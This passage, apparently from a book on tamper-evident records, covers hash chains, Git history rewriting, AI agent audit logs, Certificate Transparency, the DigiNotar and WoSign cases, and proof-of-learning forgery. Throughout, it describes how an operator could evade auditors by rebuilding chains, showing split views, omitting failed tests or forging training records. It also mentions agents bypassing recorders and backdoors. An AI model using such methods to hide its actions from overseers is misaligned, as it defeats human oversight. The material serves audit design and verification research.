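- a₅₆ = H(a₅, a₆), a₅₋₇ = H(a₅₆, H(a₇, □))
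- R₇ = H(R₄, a₅₋₇)

The tree with four entries was full, so the fifth entry required a new root on top, and the old tree became the left half of the new one. In June the auditor has R₄ from March and receives R₇ from the developer, who needs to send only one more hash, a₅₋₇. The auditor computes H(R₄, a₅₋₇) and compares the result with R₇. If they match, the first four entries are the same as in March. If the developer had changed test 2 to a pass, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash and the results would not match.

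Proofs get longer when the old tree was not full. In Crosby and Wallach's example, where a log grows from three entries to seven, the auditor needs at least four hashes (a₁₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅₋₇) because entry 3 had no partner in the old tree. But the length grows only with the depth of the tree. In a log of 80 million events, their program proved that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

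The size of a proof matters because the tree exposes tampering only when someone requests and checks a proof. Crosby and Wallach write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." A logger that knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can change the entries it covers without being caught. Random checks will eventually catch a logger that tampers regularly, so auditors don't have to check every checkpoint, but each one must have some chance of being checked. At least one auditor must also be incorruptible, and auditors must compare the checkpoints they receive, or the logger could show each of them a different log.

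History trees can also expose one kind of selective omission. A client marks certain events when it submits them, for example as failed tests, and every branch above a marked event carries the mark too. When an auditor asks for all the failures, the logger has to return them along with hashes for the unmarked branches it skipped. If it withholds a failure, the auditor finds a marked branch with no failure returned from below it. If the developer's test software had marked tests 2 and 4 as failures in March, the developer could not have answered such a request with an empty list.

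Crosby and Wallach trust clients to submit events correctly, which makes sense when the clients are customers of a logging service. In a developer's laboratory, the client is the developer's own test software, which can leave out a failure before the logger receives it.

### Git and the dates in a commit

Software developers use a hash chain every day in Git, the version-control system that Linus Torvalds created in 2005. Each saved version of a project is a *commit*, and its name is a hash that covers the contents of all the files, the name of the commit before it (its *parent*), the author, a message, and the dates of the author's change and of the commit itself. The name is therefore a content address for the entire project at that point, including its history.

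The machine that makes a commit supplies both of its dates, and the user can set them to anything. The hash therefore makes later changes to the dates detectable, but doesn't verify that they were true when recorded.

Git also has standard commands for rewriting history, which programmers use to tidy their work or remove a password saved by mistake. Say the developer's project has three commits, and the oldest, c₁, contains all five test results. In June the developer creates a new version of c₁ with three results, then recreates c₂ and c₃ on top of it with their original dates and messages. All three commits now have different names, but they form a valid chain, and Git's integrity check reports no fault.

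As with any rebuilt chain, only an outsider who kept something from the original can expose the change. A journalist who had printed the old name of c₃ in March could show that the history had changed, but not what it used to contain. A former employee with a full copy of the original project could produce the two failures. Neither could prove intent from this evidence alone, because removing a stray password would leave the same mismatch.

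Arslan, who built *Janus* (the signed log for agents mentioned earlier), committed written predictions for several experiments before running the tests. Arslan does not appear to be hiding anything, but the development history is not public and no third party timestamped it, so Arslan concedes that the registration "is the author's statement". Readers can check only that the published prompts and test cases match the hashes in each run's log.

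### Names and hashes in model repositories

Public collections of AI models and datasets use both names and hashes. On Hugging Face, the best-known, each model is a Git project with a readable name, and its owner can replace the files behind that name at any time. A program that requests the model by name alone normally gets the latest version, while one that also gives a full commit hash gets that exact version or an error. A research paper that gives only the name may therefore describe tests of files that its readers can no longer identify.

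This happened in Arslan's main experiment, in which a language model processed fifty invented loan applications. A cloud service supplied the model under a tag (a readable label that the service can move to other files), and Arslan did not record the hash behind it. Nobody can now confirm which version of the model approved six loans above the bank's limit. A recorded hash would have helped, but users of a cloud service never receive the model's files, so they have to trust the service that the hash belongs to the model that answered.

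Some image datasets are lists of web addresses. A hash of such a dataset covers only the list, so it stays the same even if the images at those addresses change or disappear.

A hash does not preserve the file it identifies. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a logging library for AI-assisted decisions that can store the hash of a confidential document instead of the document itself. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that a document is the right one, but only if the company has kept it. If the company loses the document, or says it has, the auditor has only a 64-character hash and cannot recover the contents from it.

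### The same limits in AI audit logs

AuditWeave still uses much the same basic design, linking the steps behind a decision, such as source documents, model outputs and human approvals, in a hash chain. Nakrani tested it by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events in 2,000 trials, and the checking program caught every change. As Nakrani says, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works as intended.

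In the trials, nobody rebuilt the chain after changing it. The library is not meant to stop someone who "controls the storage medium and recomputes the entire chain", and it assumes that events were honestly recorded. A company that keeps its own log controls the storage medium. In Nakrani's speed tests, recording 100,000 events took about 39 microseconds per event, so a dishonest company could rebuild a chain of that length in about four seconds. Nakrani leaves the obvious remedy, sending the latest hash to an outside service, to future work.

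*Janus* adds signatures, and its checking program verified a log of 100 million events in just over four minutes on a laptop. Arslan concedes that the signatures show who wrote a log, "not that it is the only log that writer produced". Arslan has designed but not built a way to anchor the log outside the system. For now, an auditor who obtained the latest hash separately can have the program check the log against it.

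Arslan also reports two mistakes in earlier versions. The tests for tampering removed pieces from the middle of an exported log, and the checking program caught every removal. But when someone cut pieces off the end, the rest passed, eighteen years after Ma and Tsudik had described that attack. An outside reviewer later found that the tool for rechecking the agent's recorded decisions did not require a key, so a log that a forger had signed again looked as valid as the original. Arslan has fixed both mistakes, but they show that the program an auditor runs may check less than a "tamper-evident" design calls for.

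Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, go further than Nakrani or Arslan. Their system groups an agent's actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and puts a hash that covers the tree and all earlier batches on a public blockchain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often each version of the system noticed:

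| Change to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continue the log in two conflicting versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. The conflicting logs in the bottom row matter more. Each was valid in itself, so only the hash on the blockchain exposed the second one. The first two versions of the system would also miss an operator who edits any event and then recomputes everything after it.

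With one event per second and batches of 100, an operator has less than two minutes to change an event before its batch is sealed and sent. Recording 100,000 events on the blockchain this way would cost an estimated $2.30, so price is a weak reason for longer gaps. An operator could still delay sending a batch, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an outside party would have to watch for delays.

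They also list completeness as "an explicit non-goal". If an agent bypasses the recorder, or the operator drops an event before its batch is sealed, neither the log nor the blockchain will show it. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, so that outsiders could at least confirm that nobody had modified the recorder. They have not built this, and it would not cover actions that bypassed the recorder.

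Receipts can expose some omissions. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a log for automated policy decisions, such as whether to allow a request to a model. The system returns a signed receipt to whoever made the request. If the operator later denies the decision, that person can produce the receipt and demand the matching entry. The system can also wait until the entry is on disk before it sends the receipt, which makes it harder for the operator to blame a crash for a missing record. In Beshane's test, waiting reduced throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240.

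Beshane doesn't verify the dates that callers supply. He also excludes the case of an operator who restores an old but valid copy of the whole log, or who shows different versions of it to different users. A customer with a receipt may still catch such an operator. But when a developer tests its own model, it also owns the program that makes the request, so the developer holds the receipt for a failed test and has reason to discard it.

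## Public logs with outside witnesses, from 2011

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web, after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company, in 2011. A website has a reason to keep its receipt from a log, because visitors see an error page if the site cannot show one.

When a browser connects to google.com, it has to check that the computer at the other end belongs to Google. It does this with a *certificate*, a signed file that ties the name google.com to a public key. Companies called *certificate authorities* sign these files, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In 2011 a trusted authority could sign a certificate for almost any website without telling the owner, and only the authority had a full list of what it had signed.

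DigiNotar was one of these authorities. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, traced the intruders' activity from 17 June to 22 July. A routine check on 19 July found 128 false certificates, and by 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332. It had missed one that the intruders created for Google's sites on 10 July. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, encountered that certificate before DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. Whoever used it could read people's email and steal their logins.

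DigiNotar's records could not show how many more false certificates there were. They didn't contain the Google certificate's serial number, and someone had deleted parts of the log files on several servers. Prins, whose firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in, counted 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. DigiNotar's status service normally answered "good" when browsers asked about a certificate missing from the records, until DigiNotar changed that answer to "revoked" on 1 September. The attack had come to light because a user in Iran wrote on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticises DigiNotar, which went bankrupt, for not reporting the break-in promptly.

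### From submission to checkpoint

In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed that authorities enter every certificate in public logs. The logs give a website's owner a chance to notice a false certificate, though they don't stop an authority from signing one. Each log is essentially Crosby and Wallach's history tree, with a small change in how it handles branches that are not yet full.

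Suppose a pharmacy orders a certificate for its website:

1. The authority sends a log a *precertificate*, which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The real certificate will have to contain the log's reply, so the authority cannot finish it yet.
2. The log's server checks that the signatures lead back to a known authority. This keeps out spam and shows whom to blame if the certificate is false.
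3. The server immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp*. This is a promise to add the entry to the tree within a fixed period, the *maximum merge delay*.
4. The authority puts the promise into the real certificate, signs it and delivers it to the pharmacy.
5. The server adds its new entries to the tree at intervals and signs the new root, which is the log's latest checkpoint.
6. A customer's browser checks the signature on the promise when it opens the pharmacy's site. It doesn't contact the log, so the page loads without delay.

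Under the protocol, signing a false precertificate is as serious as signing a false certificate, so an authority cannot excuse itself by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

Two kinds of reader then check the logs. A *monitor* downloads every new entry, confirms that the entries produce the signed root, and looks for certificates that a website's owner did not order. An *auditor* has only partial information about the log. It asks for an inclusion proof if it has a promise older than the merge delay, and for a consistency proof if it has two checkpoints. If the operator cannot supply the proof, its signature on the promise or checkpoints is evidence against it.

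Had browsers required all this in 2011, DigiNotar's intruders could still have signed a certificate for Google. To use it, they would have had to put it in a public log, where Google, if it was checking, could have found it within the merge delay instead of seven weeks later. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs do not detect false certificates by themselves, so a small business that never checks them gets much less protection than Google does.

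### What browsers enforce

Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Chrome rejects certificates from publicly trusted authorities unless they come with enough promises from logs. A certificate that contains its promises needs two if it is valid for up to 180 days and three if it is valid for longer. The promises must come from different logs run by at least two organisations. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing the rule after 70 days without a new list of approved logs, because it might otherwise reject websites that use newer logs.

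Chrome's rules allow a certificate authority to skip the logs, but its unlogged certificates do not work in Chrome, so it has little to sell.

Firefox was much slower to do this. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced the requirement in February 2025, more than thirteen years after the DigiNotar attack. Firefox essentially requires two promises to log each certificate. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox 145 brought the requirement to Android.

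For years, Chrome also required one promise from a log that Google ran. Ristić (2022) explains in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that there were few other operators at first. In March 2021 Chrome began auditing promises from all logs, and Google's *Chrome CT Policy Update* dropped the requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Website owners no longer have to trust Google to be an honest custodian, but they do have to trust that two operators will not both cheat.

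Google still decides which logs Chrome accepts. Its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires a new operator to declare that it is independent of the existing ones. Google tests whether the log only grows and looks the same "from every point of view", both before and after approving it. It can remove a log at any time and for any reason.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

Google tests for a uniform view because a log operator can show different logs to different readers and still pass every proof. Suppose the fictional developer runs a public log of its safety tests. On 3 March it gives its insurer a checkpoint that covers all five results. It also builds a second tree with only the three passes and gives the regulator a checkpoint for it. From then on it adds new entries to both trees. It computes the insurer's consistency proofs from the first tree and the regulator's from the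 second. Each reader sees a log that only grows, and neither can tell that a second tree exists.

On the web, a dishonest log operator could put a false Google certificate only in the version of the tree that its victims see. The operator would need help from a certificate authority, but authorities choose which approved logs to use, so a dishonest authority could choose logs whose operators would cooperate.

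Laurie and colleagues expected readers to expose split views by exchanging the checkpoints they receive, a practice called *gossip*. If the insurer and the regulator compare checkpoints and the developer cannot produce a consistency proof between them, the signatures on the two checkpoints prove that the developer cheated. But the 2013 protocol left the method of exchange to a later document. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that publishes internet standards, says readers have to treat each log as a "trusted third party" because the log can show them different views.

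Gossip works only if the deceived readers can reach each other, directly or through someone else. The insurer may not know that the regulator reads the log, and an attacker who controls a country's internet connections can block the messages. Asking about a particular certificate can also reveal which site a web user visited, so Laurie and colleagues suggest asking about certificates in batches or going through a trusted auditor. Even when gossip works, it may expose the fraud only after somebody has relied on the false view.

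*Witnesses* compare a log's checkpoints before readers accept them. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses from an agreed list have signed it, so readers don't need to contact each other.

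The number of signatures a reader should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose the insurer and the regulator use the same list of five witnesses and require three signatures. Four witnesses are honest, and the developer has bribed the fifth. The developer shows the five-result tree to two of the honest witnesses and the three-result tree to the other two. The fifth signs both. Each checkpoint has three signatures, so one bribe was enough for a split view. If the readers had required four signatures, the developer would have needed to bribe three witnesses.

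In general, let there be *n* witnesses, of whom *f* are dishonest, and let readers require *k* signatures. Each honest witness signs for only one tree and each dishonest one can sign for both, so the two trees together get at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f* signatures. They need 2*k*. A split view is therefore impossible if 2*k* > *n* + *f*. For five witnesses this gives:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that would halt the log |
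|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last column shows the drawback of a high threshold. If readers require all five signatures, one broken server or one malicious witness can stop them from accepting anything new.

The arithmetic also holds only if the witnesses are separate parties and all readers use the same list of witnesses. Five witnesses run by the developer's contractors offer no more protection than one. If the insurer and the regulator have lists with no names in common, the developer can show each group of witnesses a different tree without bribing anyone. Witnesses also check only that a log grows consistently, so they would countersign a log that had left out the two failed tests from the start.

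### How logs have failed

The known failures of Certificate Transparency logs look mostly like accidents. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases the log never added a certificate it had promised to add, and in four it produced inconsistent checkpoints. Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, attributes two of the 23 to cosmic rays. According to transparency.dev's summary of his talk on the subject, checks intended to catch malicious logs have in practice caught innocent mistakes.

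One of these mistakes followed an outage at Amazon's storage service on 28 February 2017. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Topletz, 2017) reported that a log run by the security company Venafi had restored data automatically during its recovery and then published checkpoints that contradicted each other. No certificates were lost, but an outsider who saw only the checkpoints could not have told this error from an attempted split view.

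A Spanish authority, Izenpe, used the same signing key for its test log and its public log. Ayer argued in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016) that Chrome should presume the public log had broken the rules and disqualify it. Otherwise, an operator caught with two conflicting checkpoints could claim that one came from a test, and no signature would ever prove anything. Counting the doubt against the custodian seemed harsh in the case of lost AI records, but it is easier to defend here because an authority that loses one log can use another, whereas a firm that loses its own records cannot replace them.

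### WoSign's missing weeks

In 2016, Certificate Transparency helped catch an authority that had backdated its own certificates. Browser makers were phasing out SHA-1, a hash function that was no longer secure. Industry rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by reading the start date in each certificate. But the authority writes that date, so it could issue a SHA-1 certificate in 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it. Some companies badly wanted such certificates, especially payment processors with old equipment that could not handle the newer function.

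Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, an investigation by the maker of Firefox, examined 62 SHA-1 certificates from the Chinese certificate authority WoSign. All of them had start dates on Sunday, 20 December 2015, China time, although WoSign otherwise issued this type of certificate almost entirely on working days. Their start times were spread over the full 24 hours, while those of other certificates of this type fell mostly within office hours, with a visible dip at lunchtime. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that WoSign's staff had worked all day and night that Sunday approving a record number of requests.

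This evidence was circumstantial, but six of the certificates also contained log promises, with timestamps 10 to 28 days after the certificate's start date. The promise is part of what the authority signs, so WoSign must have signed each certificate after the log issued its promise. One, for my.xbniao.com, had a start date of 20 December and a promise from 18 January. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind containing promises, and in all but these six, the two dates were within 51 hours of each other.

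WoSign sent these six to a log because they were "extended validation" certificates, for which Chrome showed a special mark of identity only if they contained log promises. The customers wanted the mark, so WoSign had to get a timestamp from somebody else. The other 56 certificates did not need promises and had none, so Mozilla had no cryptographic proof for those.

Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a running list of the authority's problems, shows that in three of the six proofs the promise dated from 31 December 2015, just before the ban, so WoSign gained nothing by backdating those certificates. The list gives an estimate of "probably 67" backdated certificates in all, compared with 62 in the investigation.

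Mozilla found more evidence at StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought in November 2015 without disclosing it. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate from another supplier that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a new SHA-1 certificate that StartCom had issued to Tyro appeared in a public log. Its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla found it more plausible that Tyro had urgently needed a certificate in May and StartCom had used WoSign's system to backdate one. The alternative was that Tyro had ordered it six months early from a company it had never used, then kept it unused until the old one expired.

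WoSign admitted that it had wrongly issued the six certificates with log promises, but blamed delays and a software bug. It also admitted to two others with the same December date, which a researcher had obtained in mid-2016 by changing a setting in a request to StartCom. These were the cases where an outsider could prove the date. WoSign insisted that the rest were genuine certificates from 2015.

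Browser makers were not persuaded. Whalley (2016), in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, announced that Google had concluded that WoSign "knowingly and intentionally" issued certificates improperly. Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that Firefox would reject certificates from either company with start dates after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also blocked the backdated certificates it had identified and stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor, which had missed several of the company's problems.

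Mozilla's cut-off relied on the start date that WoSign had been falsifying. Mozilla knew this, and threatened to withdraw all trust immediately and permanently if it found any more backdating. Google relied less on WoSign's word. For a time, Chrome kept accepting older certificates only if they had the required log promises or belonged to known customers. Google's *Final removal of trust in WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2017) ended this exception, starting with Chrome 61.

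The stock-option studies could only estimate how common backdating was, but the log promises let Mozilla identify individual certificates. Such evidence depends on what the subject has to submit. If Chrome had not offered that special mark, WoSign could have kept all 62 certificates out of the logs and contested every one.

### Model files and serving software

The method is easiest to apply to AI when someone has to receive an item before it can be used, as with a downloadable model. For each release, the developer would sign a list of the files' hashes and submit it to a public log with outside witnesses. The program that loads the model would recompute the hashes and would not run any file whose hash was not in the logged list.

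A hospital using such a program could confirm that it had the same files as everyone else. If the developer replaced the files under an old version name, or made a special version for one customer, the new hashes would have to appear in the log, where a monitor could ask about them. An ordinary RFC 3161 timestamp would not expose the second version. But a log of hashes would not show how the developer made the model, so a model trained on undisclosed data would still have a valid entry.

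Most customers of a cloud service never receive the model's files, so they have nothing to hash. A log can help here too if the server has a processor that can prove which software it is running:

1. The company submits the hash of each version of its server software to a public log and lets researchers inspect the software itself.
2. When a server starts, its processor computes the hash of the software and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
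3. Before sending a prompt, the user's phone checks that signature and looks for an entry with the same hash in the log.
4. If there is no entry, the phone refuses to send the prompt.

To run a version that secretly stored prompts, a company would then have to publish that version's hash. Researchers could ask to see the software behind the hash, and a refusal would be suspicious. If the company published only hashes, researchers would know that the software had changed but not what it did.

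Users would still depend on the chip maker and on the program in the phone. If the same company writes the phone's software, it could send one person an update that skips the check. A company that ran the log without witnesses could also show the secret version to a few phones and leave it out of the tree that researchers see. Even if all of this worked, the log would cover only the software that handles the prompt. To identify the model as well, the company would have to include the hash of the model's files in what the processor signs.

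### What refusal can force

The main objection to public logs is that they contain only what someone submits. DigiNotar's intruders would not have submitted their certificates, and a developer with two failed tests would not want to publish them. Certificate Transparency is meant to address this by making unlogged certificates useless. Laurie and colleagues wrote that browsers should eventually refuse them, which would give certificate authorities little choice but to submit their certificates.

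A newer design would stop authorities from issuing a certificate first and logging it later. Google is preparing to move websites to certificates that can withstand quantum computers, but these need much larger signatures than today's. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to deal with this. Under the planned system, called Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority signs one root for a large batch of certificates, and each website presents a short inclusion proof. A certificate "cannot exist without being included in the tree", according to DigiCert (2026), a company that sells certificates. DigiCert also says Google plans to set up a separate list of trusted authorities for these certificates in the third quarter of 2027.

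Refusal works for certificates because a certificate has no value until a browser accepts it. Released model files and serving software are similar, since the developer wants other people's machines to accept them. A failed safety test is different because the result is useful to the developer as soon as the test ends, whether or not anyone outside accepts it. The same is true of a list of training data or a report on an incident inside the company.

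If the regulator accepts only test results in a witnessed log, the fictional developer must log the results it wants to use but can still hide its failures. It can run its five tests privately and log only the three passes. It can also rerun a failed test until the model passes and log only the last attempt.

To catch the failures, someone has to make the developer log each test before it knows the result. An outside body could do this by keeping the test questions secret and releasing a set only after the developer had logged a request for it. If the developer logged five requests in March and three results in June, the log would show that two results were missing. The developer could still claim that a computer had crashed, but it would have to explain each missing result, and the regulator could require a new test with fresh questions.

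This depends on the developer needing something from outside. If it wrote the questions and runs them on its own computers, it can test the model as often as it likes without a log entry. It could also practise on similar questions and request the official set only when it expected to pass. The regulator could then receive a complete and honest report of the official test without learning of any earlier failures.

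## Training records that a developer can forge, from 2021

Training produces a model, which a regulator can compare with the developer's account of how it was made, whereas a failed safety test leaves little except its record. A model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small language model today has about a billion.

Suppose the fictional developer trained its model on a collection that included pirated books, then gave the regulator a data list without them. The regulator cannot work out the true list from the weights, because two datasets with no examples in common can produce practically identical weights, according to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). The paper examines developers' promises to remove someone's data from a model and concludes that the finished weights cannot prove the removal.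 An auditor also needs evidence of the steps that produced them.

### Replaying the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record of those steps that an outsider could partly repeat. In each step of training, the software runs the model on a small batch of examples and measures its average error, L. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

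Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ)

Wₜ stands for all the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48.

During training, the developer keeps:

- a snapshot of the weights every k steps (engineers call this a checkpoint, but it is a copy of the model, not a hash of a log)
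- a list of which examples went into each batch
- a signature of those examples, so that nobody can replace them later
- the settings, such as the learning rate.

The developer encrypts its training record for the verifier, signs it and can have it timestamped. The verifier first runs a statistical test on the starting weights. If they don't look random, the developer must provide a separate proof for the model it started from. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the largest changes between snapshots, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain conspicuous jumps. It loads the earlier snapshot, repeats the k training steps that followed on the examples listed in the record, and accepts the result if it lies within a tolerance δ of the later snapshot.

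The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

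These errors grow over a training run. Jia and colleagues measured them on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two unrelated models. The error was 0.001 after they repeated a single step, but 0.955 after they repeated all 78,000 steps with the same data, order and starting weights, which made the copy almost as different from the original as an unrelated model. A verifier therefore has to check short stretches, each starting from a stored snapshot.

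### A tolerance that lets forgeries through

Jia and colleagues were concerned with a thief who steals a finished model and wants credit for training it, rather than with someone like the fictional developer. They argued that forging the record would take the thief at least as much computing as honest training, but they could show this only for the strategies they had considered.

Within five months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported a forgery that required less computation. Honest training of the image classifier takes 78,000 gradient computations. Each step in the forged record took 31, and the record passed every comparison once it had a little over 1,000 steps, so the forgery needed about 40% as many gradient computations as honest training. The forger had to alter the training images slightly, so a verifier that already had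 a hash of the original dataset would have detected the change.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only if the forger could choose how often to store a snapshot, which the verifier should decide. Their own attacks did not need that advantage. Jia was a lead author of both this paper and the original proposal.

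The verification method relied on the false assumption that a single fixed tolerance could separate hardware noise from false steps. Nobody has a precise model of the noise, and honest steps vary in size during training, so a tolerance loose enough for every honest step also accepts some false ones. Fang and colleagues' forged records passed even when the verifier checked every stored change. Making them required no training, and each recorded step took less computation than running the model once. The rule of checking the largest changes weakened the method further, because a forger who knows the rule can predict which changes the verifier will check.

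Fang and colleagues did not find a computationally efficient way to forge a record in which every step is genuine, and nobody knows whether one exists. They concluded that a provably secure version of the scheme would require a better theory of how neural networks learn. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust and scalable version as an open problem.

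The fictional developer is in a stronger position than the thief because it has the real snapshots and has already paid for the training. It may also be willing to pay again to hide the books, so even if forgery cost as much as training, that would not protect the regulator.

### Different data, nearly the same step

To hide the books, the developer needs a record that lists other texts in their place. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a record as valid if repeating each step on the recorded batch gives weights within a small distance of the next recorded ones. The recorded batch does not have to be the one the developer used. If an innocent batch produces nearly the same gradient as a batch with pirated text, the record can list the innocent one and still be valid. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* calls two datasets *forgeable*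 when either could have produced the same weights in this way, allowing for a small error at each step.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the substitute batches produced by existing attacks did not match the original gradients closely enough, so a verifier could easily detect them. In theory, infinitely many batches may share a gradient if their values can be any numbers, but a forger has to find one made of permissible data, such as images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

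This makes data forging a weaker threat than the 2021 result suggests, at least for now. But it helps only a verifier who sets a tolerance tight enough to detect the mismatch, and Fang and colleagues had shown that the tolerance is hard to set.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, assumed that the developer might be lying. They wanted a check that would work against any dishonest developer with a feasible amount of computing, even one who used more than the original training run required. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and model snapshots, and the verifier looks for signs that they are inconsistent with one another.

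Before training, the developer has to derive a random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the examples. If the developer later replaces one pirated book in the list, the seed changes and produces an unrelated order. The snapshots will then match the old order, which the declared data could not have produced.

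To find out which order the snapshots fit, the verifier uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For an example d and a snapshot W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average error on texts kept out of training − error on d

This value, M, usually jumps at the first snapshot after the model trains on d, then fades. If the developer claims to have trained on certain texts between snapshots 7 and 8, M for those texts should rise at snapshot 8. Snapshots that a forger simply made up do not show this pattern.

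The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the verifier records the jump for many texts kept out of training and finds the level that 10% of them fall below. Texts the developer skipped should behave like these, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If only 1% of all the declared texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about a tenth of them, since 10% of one tenth is 1%.

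Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They simulated developers who had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a stretch of data. Checking 1% of the texts was enough to consistently distinguish even the 5% omission from honest training. Their new tests together used 1.3% as much computing as the original run, though a verifier that finds something suspicious still has to repeat that stretch of training.

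For the pirated books, the verifier has to detect added data, which is much harder because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorized an unknown text. But extra data makes the weights move further than they should between two snapshots. In the experiments, this was visible when the developer secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch, or 5% more data in the form of computer code. Retraining that stretch then confirmed the fraud. If the developer spreads the additions over much of the run, a few randomly chosen stretches should include at least one of them.

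Choi and colleagues say that the method misses a modest amount of extra data added in a few stretches of training. It therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with very little data. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. A developer might hide larger changes by using a lower learning rate than it reported, but Choi and colleagues did not determine whether this would work without damaging the model. The memory effect weakens towards the end of training.

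The seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because those attempts don't exist before training starts. This is a serious gap, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. Verifiers may also lack access to the evidence they need. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, suggests using proof-of-learning to catch companies that train on their own scraped data first and the trust's data afterwards, but acknowledges that companies may not want to reveal the snapshots this requires. A verifier needs the training data too, which a developer may have deleted by the time a dispute reaches court.

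### Training without a tolerance

If every computer rounded in the same way, a verifier could require an exact match, and a forger could not pass off discrepancies as rounding differences. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained this way. Gensyn has published all 400 billion tokens of the model's training data, the code, a snapshot for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

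Gensyn's software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine. It also makes each random number depend only on the seed and a position, so the random numbers are the same however many processors share the work. An auditor with an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop can repeat any step of a run that used 48 data-centre chips and get the same result to the last bit.

At that scale, this training cost about five times as much as well-optimised ordinary training. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B does worse on standard tests.

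Repeating the whole run on one ordinary machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps of the 80,957 in the run. If volunteers check 1,000 steps at random, they have about a 1.2% chance of including any particular false step. Each step covers up to 4.7 million tokens, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to create a backdoor. The claim that the record proves exactly how the model was trained is therefore true only if someone has checked every step. The auditors also depend on Gensyn, the company they are auditing, for the software that does the arithmetic, and Gensyn describes that software as proprietary.

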